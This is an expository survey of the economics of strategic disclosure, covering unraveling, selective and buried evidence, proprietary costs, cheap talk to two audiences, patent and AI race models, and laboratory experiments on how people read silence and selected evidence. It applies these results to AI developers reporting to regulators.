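A unanimity rule blocks the bill, because the bill could pass only if each legislator assigned her own state a probability of at least 1/2, and three such probabilities can't add up to 1. All three legislators then get 0, which is better than −1/3. Revealing the exact state would also stop the bill under majority rule, because only one legislator gains in each state. Alonso and Câmara identify conditions under which most voters prefer a supermajority or unanimity rule, since the politician then has to provide more information. Under unanimity, however, one member can block a bill that would benefit all the others.

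### True studies, selected or buried

Officials get much of what they know about an industry from the industry itself. According to *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), regulators depend on firms for facts about risks and the cost of reducing them, but firms have reasons to be selective about what they share.

A firm can also selectively share research it had no part in. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner model a propagandist who passes on to policymakers only the genuine findings that suit him. The scientists see one another's results and can settle on the truth while the policymakers move towards the opposite view. The tobacco industry's campaigns inspired the model.

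Small studies give a propagandist more misleading results to cite. Suppose a product is harmful, and its true effect is half as large as the typical random error in a small study. About 31 of every 100 such studies will then find no harm by chance, and a lobbyist can send all 31 to a legislator. If the scientists had pooled the same subjects into ten studies, each ten times as large, the lobbyist would have about a 44 percent chance of finding even one. Honest outsiders published all these results, so requiring the company to disclose its own tests would change nothing. The legislator would have to look at all the studies, or ask someone who had.

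A firm can also overwhelm a regulator by disclosing too much. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) defines *information capture* as the use of excessive information to gain control over a regulatory decision. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule and may have to defend their response in court, so they can't easily ignore a long technical submission. Groups with less money may drop out because they can't afford to read it all.

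A firm can hide a damaging document by submitting it among many harmless ones, and a duty to disclose everything gives it an excuse to do so. Assuming the worst about whatever a firm withholds doesn't help the regulator here, because the firm has withheld nothing. Suppose one document in a file reveals a serious problem, and the regulator has time to read 50 documents, chosen at random. If the file contains 100 documents, she has a 50 percent chance of finding it. If the firm adds 900 harmless ones, her chance falls to 5 percent.

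### When opponents correct each other

The main argument against this pessimism is that officials rarely hear from only one side. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that competition between informed parties can lead to the right decision even if the decision-maker is too naive to be skeptical. Suppose a model's safety level is 3, and both the developer and a group opposed to its release can prove it. Any mistake the regulator makes about the level then gives one of them a reason to correct her. If she believes it is 4, the group proves that it is 3, and if she believes it is 2, the developer does.

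Opponents can also make up for weak tests. In the approval game, the developer's best test leaves the regulator's probability that the model is safe at 0 or 0.5. Suppose an opponent who wants refusal can also run tests. At 0.5 the regulator would approve, so the opponent has nothing to lose from a conclusive test, which leads to refusal half the time. The opponent has the same reason to test at any higher probability short of 1. Below 0.5, the developer has a reason to test further, unless the model is certainly unsafe. Testing therefore ends only when the regulator knows the truth. She then approves 30 models in 100 instead of 60 and makes no mistakes.

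Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that competition can reduce information unless each party can add whatever information it likes to what the others provide. An advocacy group that can test only released models doesn't meet this condition, because only the developer can run tests before release.

Milgrom and Roberts's argument also depends on the parties having opposed interests. If two AI developers compete for customers but both want lenient regulation, neither will volunteer proof that their whole class of models is dangerous. The people who would be harmed may not know enough to object. Proof from an opponent is also of little use if the regulator never reaches it in a file of 1,000 documents.

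Even well-informed and strictly opposed parties can mislead an audience that takes what it sees at face value. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which one fifth of all findings have the value 9 and four fifths have the value 4, so the average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and shows only 9s, and the other shows only 4s. If a hearing gives both sides equal time and they fill it, the audience sees as many 9s as 4s and estimates 6.5, because it gives the rare findings as much weight as the common ones.

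Cao and Sun's remedy is to assign each slot to a particular study before anyone knows the results, and to leave the slot empty if the advocate withholds that study. With 100 slots each, the first advocate fills 20 with nines and the second fills 80 with fours. The average is 5, so the audience reaches the right answer without having to be skeptical. Equal numbers of slots work because both sides draw on the same kind of evidence. If the first advocate had 300 slots and the second still had 100, the audience would see 60 nines and 80 fours, and its estimate would rise to about 6.1.

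## Theory of disclosure that rivals also see

When a developer proves something about its model to investors or a regulator, its rivals may learn from the proof too, which gives disclosure a proprietary cost. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added this kind of cost to the unraveling argument and found that some companies then withhold their evidence even though everyone knows they have it.

### The cut-off for disclosure

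Suppose a company's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The manager knows the value and can prove it to investors, but rivals then learn enough to reduce that value by 15. Investors pay what they expect the company to be worth, and the manager wants the highest price.

If investors pay P for a silent company, a manager gains from disclosure when the company's value minus 15 is more than P. There is therefore a cut-off T, equal to P + 15, above which companies disclose. The silent companies are spread evenly between 0 and T, so they are worth T/2 on average, and that is what investors pay for them. This gives

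T − 15 = T/2

so T is 30. A company worth exactly 30 gets 15 either way. One worth 29 would get 14 by disclosing, so it stays silent and gets 15. Silence no longer means the worst, because a silent company may be worth anything up to 30. As Zhu (2015) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure*, investors can't tell whether such a company has bad news or has good news that isn't good enough to justify the cost.

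The cut-off in this example is always twice the cost. With a cost of 5, only companies worth less than 10 stay silent, and with a cost of 50 or more, nobody discloses. The share of companies that stay silent also depends on how uncertain investors are about their values. If values ranged from 0 to 200, a cost of 15 would still give a cut-off of 30, but only 15 percent of companies would be below it, compared with 30 percent before. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports Verrecchia's related result that the cut-off falls as the manager's information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts the company more.

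Zhu suggests that the cost of disclosure may shrink over time, which would explain why some companies disclose late. If the cost fell from 15 to 5, companies worth between 10 and 30 would start to disclose. A late disclosure would then be mediocre news, and continued silence would be worse news than silence was at first.

Disclosure doesn't raise the average company's price, since investors' beliefs must average to their prior. But in the example, 70 percent of companies pay the cost of 15, so the average loss is 10.5. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, concludes that a company would prefer to commit to never disclosing. Society may still gain from disclosure if it helps rivals.

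### When the cost depends on the news

A fixed cost of disclosure is a simplification. Smith points out that the effect of good news depends on whether it is also good for rivals. An AI developer that proves it has secured cheap computing power may discourage rivals from expanding. Disclosure then has no proprietary cost to offset the benefit of impressing investors, so the unraveling argument still holds. If the developer instead proves that customers will pay a great deal for AI tools, its rivals will want to expand too.

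The second kind of news can become known even when a company would benefit from keeping it secret. Suppose two companies sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. The price is a minus their combined output, where a is 60 if demand is weak and 120 if it is strong. Weak and strong demand are equally likely, and only the first company knows which it is.

If both companies know a, each produces a/3 and earns a²/9, which is 400 when demand is weak and 1,600 when it is strong, for an average of 1,000. If the first company keeps its secret, the rival produces 30 in either case. The first company then produces 15 or 45 and earns 225 or 2,025, for an average of 1,125. Keeping the secret therefore raises its average profit by 125.

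Now suppose the manager wants a high share price. Investors who learned nothing from silence would value the company at 1,125. When demand is strong, the manager can raise that value to 1,600 by proving that demand is strong, even though doing so cuts the company's actual earnings from 2,025 to 1,600. Investors therefore take silence as a sign of weak demand. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, finds the same conflict in a similar model. The company discloses everything once it has the information, but its shareholders would have done best if it had committed to disclosing nothing.

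A manager who cares only about earnings can't keep demand secret either. When demand is weak, proving it raises earnings from 225 to 400, because the rival stops producing too much. The rival therefore takes silence as a sign of strong demand and produces 40. Silence makes investors suspect bad news and rivals suspect good news, and either suspicion is enough to reveal whether demand is strong or weak.

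*Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) gives sufficient conditions for all companies to reveal everything when they can make certifiable statements before they compete. The reasoning is easiest to follow when a company always wants to push its rivals' beliefs in the same direction. In an example from Currarini and Feri's *Information sharing in oligopoly*, costs are uncertain and every company would like its rivals to think its costs are low, so those with the lowest costs prove it, and the rest then reveal theirs too. Full disclosure can fail if rivals aren't sure that a company knows its own costs.

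A company may also withhold information when a rival is deciding whether to enter its market. Smith describes a model by Darrough and Stoughton in which an established company wants to impress investors without attracting a new competitor. If the competitor will probably enter anyway, the company has little to lose and discloses. If entry depends on the information, the company may disclose only part of it or none. In a related model by Wagenhofer, companies may disclose only middling values, presumably because these reassure investors without making the market look too attractive.

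### Deciding in advance whether to share

Companies can also choose a disclosure policy before they know what they will learn, for example by joining a trade association that collects sales figures. The choice then reveals nothing about the news. In *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Gal-Or (1985) finds that if companies compete by choosing output and are uncertain about demand, the only equilibrium is for nobody to share. The example above shows why, since secrecy earned the first company 1,125 on average and openness earned it 1,000.

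Uncertainty about costs has the opposite effect. With the same two companies, the price is now 120 minus their combined output. The rival's cost per unit is 30, and the first company's is either 0 or 60, with equal probability. If the first company keeps its cost secret, it again earns 2,025 or 225, or 1,125 on average. If it always discloses its cost, it produces 50 units when the cost is low and 10 when it is high, and earns 2,500 or 100, which raises the average to 1,300.

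The difference comes from how the rival reacts. A rival that learns demand is strong expands just when the first company would most like to sell more, but a rival that learns the first company has low costs cuts back and leaves it more of the market.

Both results reverse if companies compete by setting prices, as Xavier Vives showed in 1984 for uncertain demand. A rival that learns of strong demand raises its price, so the first company can charge more too. A rival that learns of the first company's low costs expects a price cut and lowers its own price.

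| Companies choose | Demand is uncertain | Each company's own cost is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Conceal | Disclose |
| Price | Disclose | Conceal |

Raith (1996) used a general model that includes nearly all the earlier ones to look for simpler principles behind these results. Currarini and Feri explain that disclosure has two effects in this model. Rivals can learn about their own profits, which helps the disclosing company if their reactions reinforce its plans (as when companies compete on price) and hurts it if their reactions work against its plans (as when they compete on output). Rivals also learn about the disclosing company's profits, which always helps that company in the model.

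The precision and correlation of the companies' information therefore matter more than whether it concerns demand or costs. If each company already knows the demand for its own product perfectly, it can't learn anything more about that demand from its rivals' figures, and even companies that compete on output gain by disclosing. Price competition with uncertain costs remains an exception, because it doesn't fit the profit equation that Currarini and Feri use.

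Companies that wouldn't share voluntarily may still gain from an exchange in which each shares only if the others do. With output competition and uncertain demand, Currarini and Feri report that such an exchange raises profits if

ε/δ < 2/(n + 1)

where n is the number of companies and ε/δ measures how much a rival's output depresses a company's price, relative to its own output. For two companies the ratio has to be below 2/3, and for five it has to be below 1/3. Companies selling identical products have a ratio of 1, so an industry-wide exchange never pays for them. Companies with sufficiently different products would all gain from it, yet each would do better still if it could receive the others' figures and withhold its own. Competition authorities have an interest in these results because they need to know whether an exchange of information is evidence of collusion. Li, in *Cournot Oligopoly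 with Information Sharing*, also finds that nobody shares in equilibrium, but that the outcome approaches that of full sharing as the amount of information increases.

### One statement, two audiences

In the models so far, companies could prove what they disclosed. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, study claims that the speaker cannot prove, made to two audiences whose decisions both matter to the speaker.

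Suppose a developer's model is either powerful or ordinary. Investors fund the developer if they believe the model is powerful. The funding is worth 5 to a developer with a powerful model and 2 to a developer with an ordinary one, who has less use for it. A regulator who believes the model is powerful imposes restrictions that cost either kind of developer 3.

In private, the developer always tells investors that its model is "powerful" and always tells the regulator that it is "ordinary", so neither audience learns anything. Suppose instead that both hear the same statement and believe it. A developer with a powerful model then gains 5 from investors and loses 3 from regulation by saying so, for a net gain of 2, compared with 0 if it denies it. A developer with an ordinary model would lose 1 by claiming it was powerful. Both types of developer therefore tell the truth, and both audiences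 are right to believe them. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

In this example, developers' claims reveal whether their models are powerful if the restrictions cost between 2 and 5. If the restrictions cost less than 2, developers with ordinary models also claim to have powerful ones. If they cost more than 5, developers with powerful models deny having them. Anthropic's public statements about Mythos were therefore better evidence of danger if the company expected them to lead to costly restrictions than if it expected mainly publicity.

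A second audience can also ruin communication. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its model and would gain 2 by telling the regulator, who can help fix it. A developer without a flaw has no reason to invent one, so private reports are honest. If customers would also hear the report and take away business worth 5, a developer with a flaw hides it. This effect, called *subversion*, is an argument for letting companies report some problems in confidence. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of treaty negotiations, which might turn into posturing if every statement were public.

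When a company speaks publicly to investors and a rival, both may find its statements credible, or neither may. Farrell and Gibbons describe a company that always wants to discourage a rival from entering its market but could speak credibly to investors alone. If raising money matters more to the company than deterring the rival, the rival can learn from its public statements. If deterring the rival matters more, even investors stop believing them. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein had studied the same two audiences in 1988, using signals that cost the company something to send.

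In Farrell and Gibbons's two-state model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private is also honest with both in public. But *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) considers three states and finds cases where the speaker is credible in private but no communication is credible in public.

A developer may also prefer to say nothing even if both audiences would believe the truth. Suppose that if it says nothing, investors are optimistic enough to invest and the regulator is not worried enough to impose restrictions. A developer with a powerful model then gets a payoff of 5 from silence, compared with 2 from telling the truth, and one with an ordinary model gets 2 instead of 0. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate this with a boss who has two candidates for one promotion. If he names the winner, the other will leave, so he keeps both by not revealing his choice.

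### Publishing to slow a rival down

Companies sometimes publish information to affect their rivals. Patent offices grant patents only for inventions that are new and not obvious, given what is already public. Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000) argue in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* that a company losing a patent race can use this rule against the leader by publishing its own partial results, which raises the standard that the leader's invention has to meet.

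For example, suppose a patent requires five steps of progress beyond published knowledge. The leader has taken four steps and the laggard two, and each further step is equally likely to go to either company. The leader needs one more step and the laggard three, so the laggard wins only if it takes the next three in a row, which has a probability of 12.5 percent. If the laggard publishes its two steps, the patent requires seven steps in total. The leader now needs three more and the laggard five, and the laggard's chance rises to about 23 percent. The leader learns nothing useful, because it had already taken those two steps.

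Baker and Mezzetti (2005) develop the idea formally in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*. The tactic prolongs the race, so both companies have to pay for more research. It works only if the leader hasn't yet done enough to file for a patent.

A leader may instead publish to discourage its rivals. Smith lists significant technical progress among the kinds of good news that can lead competitors to cut back, and a rival that learns it is far behind may give up. The leader would want to prove its progress without revealing its methods, and a benchmark score can do that better than a technical paper.

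### Secrets between states

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, examine a similar choice that a state faces in peacetime, whether to reveal a clandestine military capability. Revealing it may deter a rival or strengthen the state's bargaining position, but it also lets the rival prepare countermeasures. These are a form of proprietary cost, and they are most damaging when the capability is easy to counter and the state has nothing to replace it with. A state may therefore hide its best capabilities, so a rival could be making a serious mistake if it takes silence for weakness.

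A state can also gain by leaving others unsure whether it is armed. Suppose a large power gains 1 by attacking an unarmed small state and loses 4 by attacking an armed one. It holds back if the probability that the small state is armed is at least 0.2. If one of five small states is armed and none admits inspectors, all five are safe. If inspections revealed which states were armed, the large power would gain by attacking the four unarmed ones, so each of them would have a strong reason to arm.

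Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, show that ambiguity can substitute for real weapons in this way and so reduce the spread of arms. In the example, however, armed states need a reason of their own to refuse inspection, such as the threat of sanctions. Without one, armed states would prove that they had weapons, and refusing would reveal that a state had none.

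Inspections can fail even when both sides want an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promises, but not so much that it helps an enemy attack. If an inspector has to enter the bases where a state keeps its permitted forces, he may learn where they are and how to destroy them. For some weapons no level of monitoring satisfies both requirements, and the states arm even though both would prefer a treaty. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms competition between the great powers before the Second World War, in the Cold War and in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War. (Developers raise a commercial version of the objection when reviews of AI models might expose trade secrets.)

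### Knowing how close the rival is

Even if disclosure were safe for the discloser, it could change how carefully rivals behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

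Suppose two teams are competing, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team has no better option than to cut its safety to zero. The leader can then choose a safety level equal to its lead, up to the maximum of 1, and still win. If each team knows only its own capability, the problem is like bidding in a sealed auction, and each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level equal to half the highest possible capability.

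The table gives the probability of a disaster when capabilities are drawn evenly from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 2. With the wider range, differences in capability matter more relative to what a team can gain by cutting safety.

| What the teams know | Capability from 0 to 1 | Capability from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

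Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger. But much of the increase in the table comes from teams learning about themselves, which a real developer can hardly avoid. Also learning about the rival makes no difference with the narrow range and adds about 8 percentage points with the wide one. When information is public, the leader in a close race cuts its safety almost to zero. Very large leads don't make up for this, because safety can't go above 1, so a lead of 1.5 allows no more caution than a lead of 1.

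Hostility between the teams also affects safety. If a team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader can set its safety level at twice its lead, again up to 1, before the other team would rather cut corners and overtake it.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager reconsider the question in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and find that the effect of information depends on the conditions of the race. An even simpler race shows how information can either raise or lower the risk of disaster. In this race, a developer that takes care wins only if its rival isn't close, while one that rushes always wins but has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. The rival always takes care. A safe victory is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. If the developer thinks the rival is close with probability p, taking care is worth 1 − p and rushing is worth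 0.6, so it rushes when p is above 0.4.

When p is 0.3, a developer that knows only p takes care, and there is no risk of disaster. If it could see the rival's progress, it would rush 30 percent of the time, and the risk would rise to 12 percent. When p is 0.5, a developer that knows only p rushes, and the risk is 40 percent. Seeing the rival's progress would let it slow down half the time, which would reduce the risk to 20 percent.

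Knowing a rival's progress raises the risk of a disaster if developers would otherwise take care, and lowers it if they would otherwise assume that the rival is close behind. In the second case, a rival that is far behind would want to prove that, because a disaster could hurt it too. But it would have trouble proving that it has no secret project, just as a developer can't prove that it has no test logs beyond those it has disclosed.

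## Laboratory experiments on disclosure and silence

Unraveling requires receivers to treat silence as the worst news, and selected evidence misleads receivers who don't discount it. Laboratory experiments can measure how well people interpret silence and discount selected evidence, because the experimenter knows what each sender left out.

### Silence in a five-number game

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, working paper 2015, published 2021) is the closest test of unraveling. In the experiment, 324 people, most of them undergraduates, played 45 rounds in changing pairs at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In each round the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either showed it to the receiver or stayed silent. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high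 one. This is the five-level example from the theory of verifiable evidence, with a guess in place of a release decision. In theory, senders should therefore show every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 after silence.

Some subjects kept one role throughout, while others switched roles at random. One of the groups that switched roles learned the secret number after each round.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
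|---|---|---|---|
| Senders showed a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders showed a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders showed a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders showed a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders showed a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Unraveling was mostly complete, stopping at 2. Receivers treated silence as a bad sign and guessed below 3, the average guess if they had inferred nothing from it. But without feedback they lowered their guesses by only about 60 percent of the gap between 3 and the true average for silent senders. A regulator who reasoned like them, and released any model she rated at 2 or above, would release the models of silent developers even though the average level of those models was below 2.

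Senders took advantage of this. A sender with a 2 lost nothing by hiding it, while one with a 3 gave up about three quarters of a point. Senders also seem to have understood how receivers responded to silence. When Jin and colleagues asked afterwards what receivers guessed after silence, senders with fixed roles said 2.27 on average, close to the true figure of 2.24. Receivers judged senders less accurately. They thought senders showed a 2 about 27 to 32 percent of the time, when the real rate was 42 to 50 percent, so they overestimated how many 2s senders hid.

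The average guess does not show how widely receivers differed. Jin and colleagues estimated how much each receiver's guesses reflected the true mix of hidden numbers and how much they reflected a naive belief that all five numbers were equally likely. Most receivers were close to one extreme or the other.

Unraveling can fail even when receivers aren't naive. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) describes an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann in which the receiver was a computer that could not be naive, yet some senders still withheld information. The paper also reports that when senders sometimes have no evidence, behaviour has been broadly in line with Dye's theory, which predicts some concealment.

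### What kind of feedback helps

With feedback, the receivers' error almost disappeared. In the last 15 rounds, they guessed 1.50 on average after silence, and the true average was 1.46. Senders responded by showing more of their 2s. In the group with fixed roles and no feedback, the average guess was still 2.18 against a true average of 1.59, and the gap was no smaller than at the start.

This feedback was unusually good because receivers found out straight away what the sender had just hidden. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues also told everyone in the two groups with changing roles how often senders had shown and hidden each number, then ran five more rounds. Neither the guesses nor the disclosure rates changed significantly.

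Higher stakes didn't significantly reduce receivers' losses either. In a final task for the group with fixed roles, a perfect guess was worth $4.40 instead of 44 cents. The 57 receivers still lost an average of about 9 percent of what the best guess would have earned, compared with about 11 percent before. The error also appeared in a version with ten numbers and 84 subjects, whose guesses after silence averaged 3.4 when the true average was 2.6.

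Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work for products whose quality buyers soon discover, such as a cereal that is supposed to be crunchy, and to work badly for the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. A dangerous ability that a developer leaves out of a model report is more like the kitchen's cleanliness, because the regulator may learn about it only after an accident, or never.

### The best three out of fifty

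*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which senders can both conceal and select evidence, whereas in the five-number game they can only conceal it. A computer picks a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and draws N balls from it, returning each ball before drawing the next. Each ball is marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45 percent are A, 25 percent B, 20 percent C and 10 percent D, and in the yellow urn these percentages are in reverse order. The sender sees the colour of the urn and all N balls, and can show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then states the probability that the urn is red. The sender's pay rises with that probability, and the receiver's rises with its accuracy.

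K was 1 or 3, and N was 10, 50 or equal to K. Receivers always knew both numbers. The 414 subjects were undergraduates at Columbia and New York University, and each played 30 rounds under one combination of K and N. The results below come from the last 15 rounds.

An A is stronger evidence of a red urn when N, the number of balls the computer drew, is small. If the computer drew one ball, an A makes the probability of a red urn 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. If it drew 50, a sender with a yellow urn has at least one A with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, which is more than 99 percent. An A is then almost no evidence of a red urn if senders always show their best ball, and the probability should stay at about 0.5. Receivers who saw an A guessed 0.82 on average when N was 1 and 0.64 when N was 50, so they corrected for selection, but not by enough.

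In the table, the overestimate is how far receivers' guesses exceeded, on average, the best guess given how senders actually behaved, in percentage points. The last three columns measure information as the correlation between the colour of the urn and the receiver's guess. "Predicted" is the correlation in theory, "sent" is the correlation if receivers had interpreted the senders correctly, and "received" is the actual correlation.

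| Balls drawn (N) | Limit on balls shown (K) | Slots filled | Overestimate | Predicted | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 6.6 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 11.7 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 10.0 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 5.3 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 3 | 97% | 12.1 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

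When senders had only as many balls as slots, they left about a third of the slots empty. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they filled nearly every slot and chose balls with high grades. Farina and colleagues score an A as 4 and a D as 1, so a ball chosen at random averages 2.5. With 50 balls available, the balls senders showed averaged 3.6 when they could show one and 3.5 when they could show three.

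Receivers were about as bad at interpreting selected evidence as at interpreting silence. They guessed 10 to 15 points too high after a blank message, and 5 to 12 points too high after a full message whose balls the sender could have selected. When the sender had no choice about which balls to show, receivers' guesses were 5 points too high with one ball and 3 points too low with three. Selection hurt receivers more overall because it was more common. Receivers faced it in almost every round when senders had 10 or 50 balls, whereas senders who had just enough balls to fill the message concealed about a third of them.

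For messages with the same average grade, receivers with N at 10 or 50 lowered their guesses by 64 to 80 percent of the amount they should have. This measure differs from the one for the five-number game, but the result is similar, with the average receiver making about two thirds of the necessary correction. Farina and colleagues find that a mixture of fully rational receivers and others who take everything at face value can explain the pattern, which fits the split between individuals that Jin and colleagues found.

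Banning silence by requiring senders to fill every slot would change almost nothing with 10 or 50 balls, because senders already fill 95 to 100 percent of the slots. Farina and colleagues simulated this rule with one ball and one slot. The correlation stayed at 0.32 if receivers kept their habits, and rose to 0.34 if forced disclosure made their guesses right on average.

Letting senders disclose more evidence can help much more. With ten balls, raising the limit from one to three increased receivers' information from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls, it brought no improvement because almost any sender could still fill three slots with good news. A developer with thousands of test results is probably closer to the 50-ball case. The regulator may also not know how many results the developer has, which would make her task harder than that of these receivers, who always knew the number of balls.

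### Senders who avoid misleading people

With 50 balls and one slot, theory predicts that messages carry almost no information, but the correlation for the messages senders actually sent was 0.38. Much of the difference came from a minority whom Farina and colleagues call *deception averse*. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, as other senders did, but often showed their worst when it was yellow, even though they had good ones available. They made up 17 percent of senders with three slots and 50 balls, and 9 percent with three slots and ten balls.

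Deception-averse senders also explain why mandatory disclosure helps so little when senders don't have several draws to choose from. If such a sender draws a single A from a yellow urn, he may prefer to show nothing, and the receiver then learns the truth about the urn from his silence. Forcing him to show the A would mislead her.

Earlier experiments on cheap talk, in which senders can lie freely, had similar results. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, found that senders reveal more than the equilibrium predicts. Farina and colleagues report that Cai and Wang attribute this to an aversion to lying, and that receivers in such experiments typically trust senders too much. Experiments on verifiable evidence, by contrast, mostly find that senders reveal too little, partly because the theory in those experiments predicts full disclosure, so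 senders can depart from it only by revealing less. In the urn experiment, senders could reveal too much or too little, and both errors occurred.

Expecting the same restraint from a company would be risky. Deception-averse senders earned 14 points less per round than the typical self-interested sender when there were 50 balls, and 28 points less when there were ten, or about 17 and 34 cents at the experiment's exchange rate. A developer might have to give up a product launch to avoid deception. However, the people who write a model report don't always profit directly from approval, and some may refuse to sign a misleading one.

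Commitment also affects how much senders reveal, and the effect depends on whether the receiver can check what they say. In the approval game, the correlation between safety and approval is zero under cheap talk and 0.53 under the best test announced in advance. With verifiable evidence, the correlation is 1 without commitment. A developer with full commitment can lower it to 0.53 by promising to provide proof of unsafety for only four in seven unsafe models and to stay silent about every other model.

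In a 2022 paper, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested this reversal with the partial-commitment game from the introduction. As predicted, commitment made unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable ones less so. But some senders responded too little to commitment, so verifiable messages remained more informative than unverifiable ones even where theory predicts no difference. This suggests that requiring checkable evidence is worthwhile even when a developer has promised in advance to report its results.

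### Approvals and missing attributes

Most of these receivers guessed a number or a probability, but a regulator usually has to say yes or no. In *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, Degan, Li and Xie (2023) gave the receiver a project to approve or reject. They based the game on Di Tillio and colleagues' model of strategic sample selection. In an early version, which Christopher Cotton discussed in 2017, the sender draws one piece of evidence and either reports it or draws a second one to report instead.

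Degan and colleagues varied whether the sender had private information before choosing the evidence, and whether the receiver faced a human or a robot. Human senders manipulated the evidence as predicted, and receivers didn't correct for it enough. Receivers still sometimes benefited from the manipulation, as they can in theory. Manipulation can also hurt the sender in theory, because a rational receiver becomes harder to convince, but in some cases it didn't hurt senders in the experiment. A developer may therefore have less reason than the theory implies to prove that it stopped testing early.

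A sender may disclose some of a product's attributes and leave out others, and the contrast might alert receivers. Farina and Leccese tested this with 120 undergraduates at the University of Maryland, using the five-number game without feedback. Half played with one number, and the other half played with two independent numbers. In the two-number game, the sender could show both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed each.

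Senders disclosed more bad news when they had two numbers, showing 33 percent of their 1s and 2s, compared with 17 percent when they had only one number. They showed just one of the two numbers in more than a third of rounds, and in 87 percent of those cases the hidden number was no higher than the one they showed. Senders said they expected receivers to guess 1.97 on average after complete silence, but only 1.75 for a hidden number when the other was shown.

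Senders disclosed more because they feared a suspicion that receivers didn't have. Receivers' average guess for a hidden number was 2.25 in the game with one number and 2.58 in the game with two, while the hidden numbers actually averaged about 1.8 and 1.9. Nobody received feedback, so senders never found this out. A developer that learned from experience how regulators respond to gaps in its disclosures might go back to hiding more.

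Competition between senders may reduce concealment more than a receiver's skepticism does. Farina and Leccese describe an experiment by Sheth (2021) in which the receiver chose between two senders, and each concealed less than a lone sender did. The senders expected the receiver to deal more often with whoever disclosed, but they didn't expect her to be more skeptical. Buyers of AI models can put this kind of pressure on developers by choosing the more open one, but a regulator can't, because it has to judge every model.

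### Partial information about AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied buyers of AI in *When Life Gives You AI*, an experiment with 330 participants recruited online. Each participant made 30 decisions: ten each on whether a picture showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could give their own answer or hand the task to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

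Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. Another group, which faced nine bad systems and one good one, saw a second score for data quality that identified the good system with certainty.

The accuracy score helped when most systems were good. Over ten decisions, with 30 coins paid for each right answer, participants earned about 36 more coins with the score when three systems were bad and 24 more when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was only 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. The score didn't change how often participants used AI, but it helped them avoid bad systems when they used it.

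This help shrinks as the number of bad systems grows. With three bad systems, only one of the eight with high scores is bad, but with nine, three of the four with high scores are. Participants facing nine bad systems would have done better to rely on themselves, but many kept using the AI systems. Erlei and colleagues also found that even participants who could identify the good system with certainty handed it only 58 percent of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five right answers in 30.

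The experimenters decided what to disclose in this market, so participants never had to wonder why a score was missing. The experiment therefore measures how well people use incomplete evidence, not whether they are suspicious of the party supplying it. It also qualifies the finding that feedback helps. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, but their estimates of how many systems were bad barely improved. They guessed too many when there were three and too few when there were six or nine. One right or wrong answer gives little information about a pool of ten systems, particularly when a new pool arrives each round. Subjects in the five-number game, by contrast, saw exactly what the sender had hidden.

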